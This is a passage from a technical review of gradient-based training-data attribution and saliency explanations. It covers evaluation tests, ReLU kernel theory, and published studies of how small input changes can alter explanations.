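| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |

Gradient length explains most of the gap between Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot. If a suitable training example has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test case, its dot product is 0.9 times the length of the test case's gradient. An unrelated example with a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.1 reaches 2 times that length, so Grad-Dot ranks it higher. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that Grad-Dot and the influence function repeatedly selected the same few images with very long gradients, whatever the class of the test case. With a small convolutional network, the influence function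 chose the right class 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. Cancelling the lengths raised the influence function's success rate from 9% to 82% on MNIST but only from 10% to 12% on CIFAR-10.

Later work supports the preference for cosines. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares the ten training images that each method ranks highest for a test image. The images from Grad-Cos looked similar to the test image, while many from the influence function appeared to be outliers or high-loss images. *Influcoder* (2026), which ranks training text for language models, uses cosines to avoid overweighting examples with large gradients, and omits the Hessian because estimating it can be unstable.

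The near-perfect score on the identical class test is less impressive than it looks, because the loss gradient is computed from the label. Hanawa and colleagues show this for logistic regression, where Grad-Cos equals the cosine of the two inputs times the cosine of their residuals. A residual is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a test image gets the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With "cat" as the predicted label, its residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the cosine is 0.96. A training dog with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has the residual (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.72. Two examples with the same label can never have a negative residual cosine, so the score favours training examples from the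 predicted class even before the inputs are compared.

The identical subclass test is more informative because residuals alone do no better than chance on it. Grad-Cos scores 0.753 on this test, only slightly higher than the cosine of all hidden layers at 0.738. The hidden-layer measure failed the randomization test, however, because its rankings hardly changed on some datasets.

None of the three tests establishes faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues describe the randomization test as a minimal requirement for faithfulness and the other two as tests of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user. A method that picked a random training example from the predicted class would score perfectly on the identical class test and also pass the randomization test. Hanawa and colleagues argue that plausibility matters because people stop trusting a model whose explanations look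 illogical, even if its predictions are right.

K and Søgaard object to the identical class test because the example that matters can come from another class. To learn what a cat is, a network also needs pictures without cats, and an example near the decision boundary can affect a prediction more than a typical member of the same class. If an explanation should show what shaped the prediction, a method may be right to sometimes return a dog for a cat, but the test would penalize it for doing so.

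### How closely the scores follow the network

A more direct check of faithfulness is to predict the network's outputs from gradient similarities. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, replaced each network with a surrogate, a linear model whose only inputs are the similarities between the test case and every training example. They measured similarity with a form of gradient cosine computed from the outputs for all classes, without the loss. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the surrogate and the network agreed when ranking test cases by the probability of the correct class. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of test cases ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

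Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the two models agreed on roughly 85% to 94% of pairs. Normalization mattered here too, since without it τ fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for the image network ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.5 for the language model BERT. Similarities computed from the last hidden layer gave 0.63 and 0.52, respectively.

These results are better evidence of faithfulness than same-class matches, but they don't show that the network and the surrogate reach their outputs in the same way. Engel and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the same training labels as the network, so two competent models would agree to some extent anyway. The gap between the kernels suggests that gradient cosines add something beyond this agreement. But similarities based on hidden layers did better on a second measure, which compares the two models' mistakes. For BERT,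 the last hidden layer scored 0.91, against 0.67 for gradient cosines.

Computing time is another obstacle. The full calculation took 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT. Compressing the gradients with a random projection cut this to 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT, and τ fell only to 0.74 and 0.80, respectively.

Engel and colleagues also question the usual practice of showing users only the few highest-ranked examples. In their surrogates, the output came from small contributions by a great many training images, never mainly from a handful, so they think a short list could mislead users if it is shown without the full distribution of contributions. The path-kernel formula is consistent with this, since it sums over the whole training set.

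### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

A high score may be specific to one training run. K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, or the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. Each task had 800 to 1,000 training examples. They compared how pairs of networks ranked these examples when the two differed only in initial weights, the order of the training data or batch size. The table shows the effect of the initial weights. Leave-one-out is the actual change in loss after removing an example and retraining. The overlap is the share of the top tenth of examples that two networks have in common.

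| Score | Rank correlation, MNIST | Overlap, MNIST | Rank correlation, CoMNIST | Overlap, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 19% | 0.00 | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 59% | 0.91 | 63% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 55% | 0.82 | 35% |

Grad-Cos looks stable when measured by correlation, but much less stable when measured by overlap. This is probably because, with two classes, every network ranks the examples with the predicted label above the others, which keeps the correlation high even if the order within the class varies. When only the data order or batch size changed, the overlap was 71–72% on MNIST and 43–50% on CoMNIST, so a user who sees only the top of the list would often see different examples after retraining.

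The scores may be sound despite this instability, since two networks with different initial weights may have learned different things from the same example, and an explanation of one need not apply to the other. But the instability means that a score can't be read as a fact about the data, for example that a certain photograph is important for recognizing dogs. It also undermines leave-one-out retraining as a standard for judging other methods, since its results barely correlate from one run to the next.

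K and Søgaard propose averaging the scores over many networks. With 20 networks in each average, the overlap for Grad-Cos rose from 62% to 89% on MNIST and from 35% to 62% on CoMNIST, while the influence function hardly improved. However, the average describes a training procedure rather than the particular network whose prediction needs explaining.

They also ran a test in which the right answer is known. They added a small mark to some training images and gave these the wrong label, so that the networks learned to associate the mark with that label. A good score should link a marked test image to the marked training images. On MNIST, every method's averaged scores did this, but on CoMNIST only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn did. In a similar test by Engel and colleagues on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity detected the marked images almost perfectly. These results support the claim that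 the scores reflect what a network learned, but an artificial mark that overrides everything else in the image is an unusually easy case.

### Gradient similarity in language models

Compressing gradients has made these methods usable on large language models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that one such method works with models of 70 billion parameters and stores each example as 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Much of this work uses gradient similarity to select training data, not to explain predictions. Gradient similarity often competes with methods that need much less computation. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models, includes gradient cosines alongside two baselines that don't estimate the effect of training: the similarity of hidden states, and BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words.

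The choice of method changes the explanation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings of the training data agreed moderately within each group but only slightly between groups. Earlier studies had found that methods that need less computation perform about as well as gradient-based ones in practical tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this is because the methods often agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their full rankings differ.

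Gradient similarity may also reflect the format of examples more than their task, which a user may not expect. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension, in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured text, so that they could vary task and format separately. After correcting for noise, the average cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format and about 0 for the same task in different kinds of format. The pattern held for models from 1 to 13 billion parameters in four families, and from early training onwards.

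The same bias appeared in data chosen by LESS, an existing selection method. When the target was a multiple-choice knowledge test, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the original pool.

This finding is consistent with the derivation. A training step on one multiple-choice question may well change the answers to other multiple-choice questions more than it changes an open answer on the same subject, and if so, the score correctly measures the step's effect. But similar gradients are not enough to infer that two examples draw on the same knowledge or skill. Kim and colleagues tested only short English questions of the kind used for fine-tuning, and they cite studies of pretraining documents in which the influential texts had a more abstract relation to the model's output.

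## What ReLU does to gradient similarity

When a ReLU unit switches on or off, part of the parameter gradient jumps, so two almost identical inputs can have noticeably different gradients. For a very wide network with random weights, a short formula gives the cosine similarity of the two gradients and therefore how much the jumps reduce it.

### Which entries of the gradient jump

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and no biases:

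f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

Here wⱼ contains the input weights of unit j, vⱼ is its output weight, and the factor √(2/m) keeps the output at a similar size for any width. The parameter gradient consists of

- for each output weight: ∂f/∂vⱼ = √(2/m) ReLU(wⱼ·x)
- for each unit's input weights: ∂f/∂wⱼ = √(2/m) vⱼx if the unit is on, and 0 if it is off

Suppose x crosses the kink of unit j, where wⱼ·x = 0, and the unit becomes active. The gradient entry for vⱼ rises continuously from 0, while the entries for wⱼ jump from 0 to √(2/m) vⱼx.

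The dot product of the gradients at two inputs is

g(x)·g(x′) = (2/m) [(x·x′) Σ vⱼ² + Σ ReLU(wⱼ·x) ReLU(wⱼ·x′)],

where the first sum runs over the units that are on for both inputs. If a kink lies between two close inputs, its unit drops out of both sums. This hardly affects the second sum, because the unit's output is close to 0 there anyway, but it removes the whole of vⱼ² from the first.

### The cosine in a very wide network

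Now let all weights be independent standard normal numbers, let both inputs have length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A unit's kink is a plane through the origin with a random direction, so it separates the two inputs with probability θ/π. As the width grows, the sums approach their averages. The part from the input weights becomes cos θ (1 − θ/π), and the part from the output weights becomes cos θ (1 − θ/π) + sin θ/π. Their total is the neural tangent kernel of this network, which Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give in an equivalent form. It equals 2 at θ = 0, so the cosine of the two gradients is

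cos θ (1 − θ/π) + sin θ/(2π) ≈ 1 − θ/(2π) − θ²/2 for small θ.

A linear network would also lose θ²/2 in gradient similarity, simply because the two inputs point in directions an angle θ apart. ReLU adds the loss of θ/(2π), because a fraction θ/π of the units switches on or off between the two inputs, and the entries that jump when a unit switches make up half of the gradient's squared length.

With a smooth activation, the loss of gradient similarity has no term linear in the angle θ. The general formula in Bietti and Mairal's paper gives a loss of about cθ²/2 for small θ, where c = (2γ₁ + γ₂)/(γ₀ + γ₁). Here γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ are the mean squares of the activation, its first derivative and its second derivative for a standard normal input. Halving a small angle therefore divides the loss by about four, whereas with ReLU it divides the loss by only about two.

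The table shows the loss of cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine) at three angles, where 0.01 radians is about 0.6 degrees. The error function, erf, is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and the averages have exact formulas for it.

| Network | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0016 | 0.021 | 0.50 |
| ReLU, gradient of output weights only | 0.00005 | 0.0049 | 0.36 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.00037 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
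| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0026 | 0.23 |
| erf | 0.00008 | 0.0077 | 0.54 |

At θ = 0.01, ReLU loses about 21 times as much similarity as erf, but the cosine is still 0.998. At θ = 0.1, ReLU loses less than 3 times as much, and beyond about θ = 0.67, erf loses more. ReLU's extra loss therefore matters mostly for near-duplicates, including slightly altered copies of an input.

Softplus with β = 100 loses much less gradient similarity than ReLU when the angle θ is well below 5/β = 0.05, but almost as much when θ is well above it. The input gradient of the maximum function behaved the same way.

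The losses for softplus with β = 1 are small partly because its scores span a narrower range. Its gradients are similar even for inputs at right angles, with a cosine of 0.54, compared with 0.16 for ReLU and 0 for erf.

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) determines how the kernel depends on the activation's behaviour at zero. Let s be the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps there. The paper's result implies that the kernel of a fully connected network of any depth contains a term proportional to θ^(2s−1). ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of none, both have s = 1, which gives the linear loss of similarity. Squared ReLU has s = 2, so its term is proportional to θ³ and negligible next to θ² at small angles. GELU, SiLU and softplus have no such term. A continuous slope is therefore enough to remove the linear loss, even if the second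 derivative jumps. The theorem does not cover gated units such as SwiGLU.

### The dispute over Lipschitz continuity

A function is Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. Bietti and Mairal prove that the gradient feature map, which takes an input to its parameter gradient in the infinite-width limit, is not Lipschitz for ReLU. This follows from the formula above. Each gradient has a squared length of 2, so the squared distance between two gradients is 4 times the drop in cosine similarity, or about 2θ/π, and the distance is about 0.8√θ. For θ = 0.01 this is 0.08, or 8 times the distance between the inputs, and for θ = 0.0001 it is 0.008, or 80 times. The ratio grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so no fixed multiple is large enough for every pair of inputs.

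They also prove that if two inputs of length 1 are a distance d apart, their gradients are at most √d + 2d apart. For close inputs, this is roughly ½-Hölder continuity, which limits the distance between outputs to a multiple of the square root of the distance between inputs. The square root comes entirely from the gradient with respect to the input weights. If the feature map uses only the gradient with respect to the output weights, it is Lipschitz with a constant of 1.

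Bietti and Mairal looked for the same effect in convolutional networks with two hidden layers, using exact infinite-width kernels and slightly deformed images of digits. As the deformations grew from zero, the distance in gradient space rose faster than the distance given by a kernel based on the last layer alone, as the theory predicts.

For smooth activations, the paper proves that the feature map is Lipschitz if the averages γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ are finite. For softplus with β = 1, it gives an upper bound of about 1.75 on the Lipschitz constant. Its softplus values for the three averages are each about 2.5 times too large, apparently because the integrals omit the factor 1/√(2π) of the normal density. Including that factor lowers the bound to about 1.1, and the feature map is still Lipschitz.

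Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, reject the negative result for ReLU. They study generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates examples and a second judges them. The first learns from the second's input gradient. If the second network is infinitely wide, training adds to its output a weighted sum of functions k(·, y), one for each training example y. Here k(x, y) is the dot product of the network's parameter gradients at x and y. Franceschi and colleagues read Bietti and Mairal's proposition as a claim that k(·, y) is not Lipschitz near y. They reply that it is Lipschitz and differentiable there, and report that numerical calculations also showed it to be Lipschitz.

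For inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ, expanding the cosine gives k(x, y) ≈ 2 − θ/π. As x moves away from y, k falls at a rate of 1/π in every direction, so its graph is a cone with its tip at y. The rate is finite, so the function is Lipschitz, as Franceschi and colleagues say, but it is not differentiable at y because a cone has no derivative at its tip.

The error is in the limit as x approaches y. For inputs of length 1, the derivative of k along the sphere is the vector y − cos θ·x multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(π sin θ). The vector has length sin θ, so the product has length 1/π however close x is to y. Franceschi and colleagues in effect replace the vector with (1 − cos θ)y, whose length shrinks like θ²/2 instead of θ, so they get a limit of 0. Their main theorem still holds, because for ReLU they claim smoothness only almost everywhere.

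Their objection also doesn't refute Bietti and Mairal, whose proposition is about the feature map, not k(·, y). The proof takes two close inputs x and y, subtracts k(·, y) from k(·, x), and divides the result by the distance between the gradients at x and y, which is 0.8√θ. Both functions are Lipschitz, but dividing their difference by such a small number makes it steep. The quotient changes by 0.8√θ between x and y, which are only θ apart, so its slope grows without limit as θ shrinks.

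For explanations, k(·, y) matters more, because Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos compare a test case with fixed training examples. The slope of the ReLU cosine formula never exceeds 0.66, so in the limit, turning the test input by an angle of 0.01 changes its cosine with any training example by at most 0.0066. The gradient vector itself moves much further, but most of that movement is nearly orthogonal to any one training example's gradient.

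### When the activation changes a ranking

If all inputs have the same length, the limiting cosine depends only on the angle between them. For ReLU it falls steadily as the angle grows to about 143 degrees. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, use the fact that such kernels can be written as power series in cos θ with no negative coefficients. For any activation, therefore, the cosine never rises as the angle grows from 0 to 90 degrees. The networks in the table thus all rank training examples within 90 degrees of the test case in the same order, from the smallest angle to the largest.

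The choice of activation can change the order in which training examples rank once the score includes the loss. In an infinitely wide classifier, the cosine between two loss gradients is the cosine from the formula above times the cosine between the two residuals, much as in logistic regression. Suppose training example A is at an angle of 0.01 to the test case with a residual cosine of 0.985, while B is at an angle of 0.1 with a residual cosine of 1.

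| Network | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.983 | 0.979 | A |
| erf | 0.985 | 0.992 | B |

ReLU gives more weight to the closeness of A, but this changes the order only if A's residual cosine is between about 0.8% and 1.9% lower than B's. If it is 5% lower, B ranks first in both networks, and if the two are equal, A does. The choice of activation mainly reorders examples whose scores are nearly tied. That can still change the explanation a user sees if there are many near-duplicates and only the top few examples are shown.

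### Depth

Gradient similarity between close inputs decreases with depth. The recursive formula in Bietti and Bach implies that, for small θ, a ReLU network with L layers of weights has a gradient cosine of about 1 − (L − 1)θ/(2π), which matches the earlier result when L = 2. At θ = 0.01, the cosine falls below 1 by about 0.0016 for two layers, 0.014 for 10 and 0.07 for 50.

The gradient for a layer's weights passes through the mask of every hidden layer between those weights and the output, and at each mask the two inputs share a fraction 1 − θ/π of the active units. The number of masks ranges from zero for the last layer's weights to L − 1 for the first layer's, and a parameter's gradient passes through half of the masks on average. The input gradient passes through all of them, so its similarity falls about twice as fast, which is the process behind shattered gradients.

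The drop in similarity remains linear in θ at every depth, so the kernel still has a cone at each training example. This seems to matter little for prediction. When Bietti and Bach classified MNIST digits with exact ReLU kernels of two to five layers, the full neural tangent kernel reached 98.46–98.53% test accuracy, and the smoother kernel that uses only the output weights reached 98.60–98.67%.

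### Finite width

In a network of finite width, the cosine similarity between gradients changes in steps. Each unit that switches on or off between two close inputs lowers it by about vⱼ²/(2m), or 1/(2m) on average. The infinite-width formula gives the average drop over random networks, but the drop in a particular network depends on how many units switch between the inputs.

For θ = 0.01 and m = 100, the expected number of kinks between the inputs is 0.3. About 73% of random networks have none and lose only about 0.00005 in gradient similarity, while the others lose about 0.006 on average. For m = 10,000, about 32 units switch, and the loss is typically within 0.0005 of its average of 0.0016. As the width grows, the kinks become more frequent but each has less effect, which Holzmüller and Schölpple compare to a random walk with smaller and more frequent steps. In a narrow network, moving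 the test input across a single kink can therefore reorder close scores, even though the limiting formula contains no jumps.

Bietti and Mairal warn that the limit may make networks look more stable than they are. Finite ReLU networks are outside the set of functions the limiting kernel describes, so they need not be as smooth as those functions. They suggest this could make the networks sensitive to deliberately altered inputs.

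### Training

Training is a larger obstacle to applying the formula. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed during training, so similarity remains a function of the angle between the inputs. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2022), in *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks*, bound the gap between the predictions of a trained network with one hidden layer and those of the kernel method. The gap shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the network's width. But their guarantee requires a width that grows like a sixth-degree polynomial in the number of training examples, which is far wider than any practical network. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may also stay close to the kernel method.

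In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training. Guo and colleagues found in small experiments that it came to reflect the classes, and that its agreement with the labels tracked the progress of training. Two inputs separated by a small angle can then have dissimilar gradients because they belong to different classes, and two distant inputs can have similar gradients. The formula for random weights doesn't capture this change or the movement of kinks towards the decision boundary during long training.

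No experiment cited here measures how much the activation changes actual explanations, for example by comparing the Grad-Cos rankings of trained networks that differ only in using ReLU or a smooth activation. Hanawa and colleagues compared scores, not activations. The claim that ReLU mainly reorders near-ties is therefore a prediction from theory. Testing it would require separating the activation's effect from the large variation between training runs that K and Søgaard found.

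## Changing an explanation by a small change to the input

For a network with random weights, theory can predict how much a gradient changes on average as the input moves, but it can't predict what happens in a trained network when someone chooses the movement deliberately. Several groups have therefore tested whether they can change an image too slightly for a person to notice, keep the network's prediction the same, and still get a different explanation. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states this condition as f(x) = f(x′) but h(x) ≠ h(x′), where x and x′ are two nearly identical inputs, f is the network and h is the explanation method.

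The experiments change the input in three ways. The first is a random change, chosen without using the network. The second is an untargeted change, found by searching for the small change that alters the explanation most. The third is a targeted change, found by searching for a small change that produces a particular explanation chosen beforehand.

### Random and untargeted changes to saliency maps

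Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, made random and untargeted changes to 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified all of them correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most ε, for example 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They explained each prediction with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

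They used two measures to compare the maps before and after the change. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if all pixels keep their order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The top-1000 overlap is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top 1,000 after the change. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels.

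Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 was enough to bring the average overlap below 30% for all three methods. This figure understates how stable the maps look to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only small patches. If the highest scores move to neighbouring pixels on the same object, the overlap drops sharply but the map still highlights the object.

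The untargeted searches changed the map far more on both measures, rank correlation and overlap. One search lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Neither changed any predicted label, and the network's confidence barely changed. The two searches had similar effects on rank correlation and overlap, but moving the centre of mass changed the map's appearance more. The distance the centre moved also matched the visible change better than the other two measures did.

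Explanations from integrated gradients were the hardest to change of the three methods, probably because integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points. Explanations were also harder to change for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues had expected this, since tiny changes to each pixel add up to more when an image has more pixels.

An explanation can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. This is hard to achieve in the simplest nonlinear model, a single function applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, because the same direction changes both the gradient and the output fastest. Deeper networks don't have this restriction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the directions that change the explanation and the prediction fastest, and found them roughly orthogonal. A search can therefore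 move a long way in the direction that changes the explanation before the prediction changes much.

Each saliency map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, so Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the maps are wrong. But a map does not reliably show how the network treats other images that look like that one, although people often read it that way.

### Roses, sunflowers and influence functions

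Ghorbani and colleagues also tested explanations that identify the training examples behind a prediction. They took InceptionNet v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer on 1,000 images to distinguish roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They then computed influence functions for 200 test images, using only the weights of the last layer, which made an exact calculation feasible.

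Each test image received a single directed change meant to reduce the influence of the three highest-ranked training images. With ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about the same size had much less effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.8.

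In one example, the highest-ranked training images for a photograph of a sunflower were other sunflowers and yellow petals. After a small change to the input, they were pink and red roses, even though the network had become more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower. In another example, the change almost completely reversed the order of the training images, so the images that had most supported the prediction now counted most heavily against it.

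This shows that explanations by training example can move too, but ReLU's jumps in the parameter gradient did not cause it. The loss gradient for the last layer is the prediction error times the features h(x), the numbers that the last layer receives. The influence of training image i on test image x is therefore

(prediction error at x) × h(x)·cᵢ,

up to sign, where the vector cᵢ depends only on the trained network and the training data. With two classes, the prediction error is a single number that scales every score equally, so a change in confidence can't reorder the training images. The new order must come from h(x), and these features change continuously with the input even in a ReLU network. The entries of the parameter gradient that jump belong to the weights of earlier layers, which the test left out. The small change to the pixels simply moved the features a long way, and a smooth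 activation would not necessarily have prevented that.

Later papers study ways to manipulate training data attribution without changing the test input. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) alters the model's parameters while preserving its test accuracy, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) considers participants in shared training who manipulate the attribution scores.

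### Explanations chosen in advance

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried a few targeted searches. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of all three kinds of saliency map to a cloud above the truck, while the network still recognised the truck. They give no averages for these searches because each image needs its own target region.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* by choosing how the whole explanation map would look. They picked two ImageNet photographs at random, computed the explanation for one, and altered the other until its explanation looked the same. For instance, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. They also used an image of a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated as the target, and the sentence appeared in the heatmap.

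They did this for 100 images with each of six methods on VGG-16, an older convolutional network with ReLU. Three of the methods were the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The others also work backwards from the output but change the calculation:

- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each layer, roughly in proportion to how much each one contributed to the layer above.
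- Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before running the gradient calculation.

With every method, the new explanations closely resembled their targets, and the altered images closely resembled the originals. No image changed class. The network's output, the full list of class probabilities, barely changed, with a median distance of the order of 10⁻³. Dombrowski and colleagues got similar results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 with the gradient method, and on CIFAR-10 with LRP.

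### A search with nothing to follow

The searches on ReLU networks face an obstacle that seems as if it should have stopped them. Improving an altered image step by step requires information about how the explanation will respond to the next small change. If the explanation is the input gradient, that response is given by the second derivative of the network's output, which is zero for a ReLU network except at the kinks. The second derivative therefore gives the search no basis for choosing a direction, wherever it starts.

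Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups therefore searched for the altered images using a copy of the network with the same weights but with softplus in place of ReLU. These images also changed the explanations of the original ReLU network.

The earlier example of two sensor readings, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), shows why this works. At (0.501, 0.500), the ReLU gradient is (1, 0) and its rate of change is zero. The softplus copy with β = 100 has gradient (p, 1 − p) with p = 0.525, and p changes with x₁ at a rate of βp(1 − p), or about 25. A search on the copy therefore finds that lowering the first reading and raising the second shifts the explanation towards the second sensor. Moving each reading by 0.001 in these directions changes the copy's gradient only slightly, but it crosses the kink in the original function, whose gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

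A smaller β gives a softer copy, which can reveal kinks that are further away, but its explanations look less like those of the original network. If the readings differ by 0.1, for example, the rate of change is about 2 for β = 10 but only 0.0045 for β = 100. Dombrowski and colleagues needed a larger β for DenseNet-121 because a softer copy's map did not resemble the ReLU network's. They got slightly better results by starting with a soft copy and sharpening it during the search, though this was not essential.

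Another way around the obstacle is to explain a different output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, use the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score. If zⱼ is the raw score for class j and pⱼ its probability, the log-probability of class i is zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its gradient is

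∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ.

Inside a linear region each ∇zⱼ is constant, but the probabilities still vary with the input. The second derivative is therefore no longer zero, and the search can run on the ReLU network itself, which makes the test simpler and closer to real use. But that derivative comes entirely from the probabilities and contains no information about where the nearest kinks are, so the search crosses them only by chance and may underestimate the worst case.

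The gradient of a ReLU network's raw score is constant inside each linear region, so if a manipulated image has a different gradient map from the original, the entire difference comes from kinks between the two images. The second derivative is zero inside each region, but this doesn't protect the gradient map from small changes to the input, because the nearest kink is usually very close.

A network without kinks may still be vulnerable to this manipulation. The softplus copy has no kinks, yet the search can succeed on it only if the copy's own explanation changes. This is weak evidence about gently curved networks, because the copy has to bend almost as sharply as ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues could also manipulate LRP maps, even though LRP's rules use weights and activations instead of the derivative of ReLU, and activations change continuously with the input. They attribute the effect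 to the curvature of the network's output, of which a kink is the extreme case, and propose smoothing the explanation as a remedy.

### What the changes mean for ordinary use

Random changes are the closest to everyday conditions, since sensor noise, compression and resizing all alter pixels independently of the network. An overlap below 30% means that individual high-scoring pixels and their exact ranking are unreliable. The broad region a map highlights seems more dependable. For influence functions, a rank correlation of 0.8 suggests that noise changes the ranking of training examples but preserves much of it.

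Untargeted searches find the worst-case change to an image, which random noise is very unlikely to produce. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the search chooses the direction of change for each one. A successful search is weak evidence of how often explanations mislead people in practice. But it rules out claims meant to hold for every image that looks a certain way, such as the claim that a network always relies on the lesion when it classifies a scan as malignant.

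Targeted changes matter when the person who supplies the input would benefit from a particular explanation. For example, a developer who chooses the images for an audit could alter them so that an objectionable decision by the network appears to rest on harmless features. The auditor would not detect this by monitoring the predictions, because they stay the same. A doctor who reads scans from the hospital's own machine has little reason to worry about such changes.

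### Tests on current networks

Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups tested only older ReLU networks. Myana and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, four of which use only GELU or SiLU. For each image, they measured the largest change in the explanation from 50 random changes to the image, and then the largest that a directed search could find within the same size limit without altering the predicted class. For networks with ReLU, they ran the search on the softplus copy and measured the result on the original. The table gives their figures for integrated gradients. The last column divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the image, so a value of 50 means that a 1% change in the image goes with a 50% change in the explanation.

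| Network | Activation | Random | Directed | Directed, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 0.69 | 2.04 | 117 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth | 0.90 | 1.76 | 41 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 0.35 | 1.27 | 65 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 0.47 | 1.29 | 52 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 0.64 | 1.39 | 78 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 0.66 | 1.17 | 66 |

Directed changes to the input altered every network's explanations roughly two to four times as much as random changes did. The relative figures are better for comparing networks because they do not depend on the scale of the scores. ResNet101, the only pure ReLU network, has the highest relative figure, about 1.5 to 2.3 times those of the four smooth networks. MobileNetV4, which also contains ReLU, has the lowest. The networks differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the activation, but it shows that smooth activations alone are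 not enough to keep explanations stable.

The results depended more on the explanation method than on the network. With ERIG, the paper's own variant of integrated gradients, the relative figures ranged from 1 to 14.

Explanations of transformers are not consistently more stable than explanations of convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied small random changes to 1,000 ImageNet images and compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks. On their sensitivity measure, where lower is more stable, the plain gradient scored 0.77 for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 2.69 for the transformer ViT-B/16. The gap was much smaller for integrated gradients, which scored 0.89 on ResNet-50 and 1.11 on ViT-B/16. Other transformers were closer to ResNet-50. For example, the plain gradient scored 0.89 on PVT-v2. A few images with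 extreme values dominate some of these averages. A method based on the variance of the gradient under noise scored 73 on the transformer Swin-B but 0.86 on PVT-v2.

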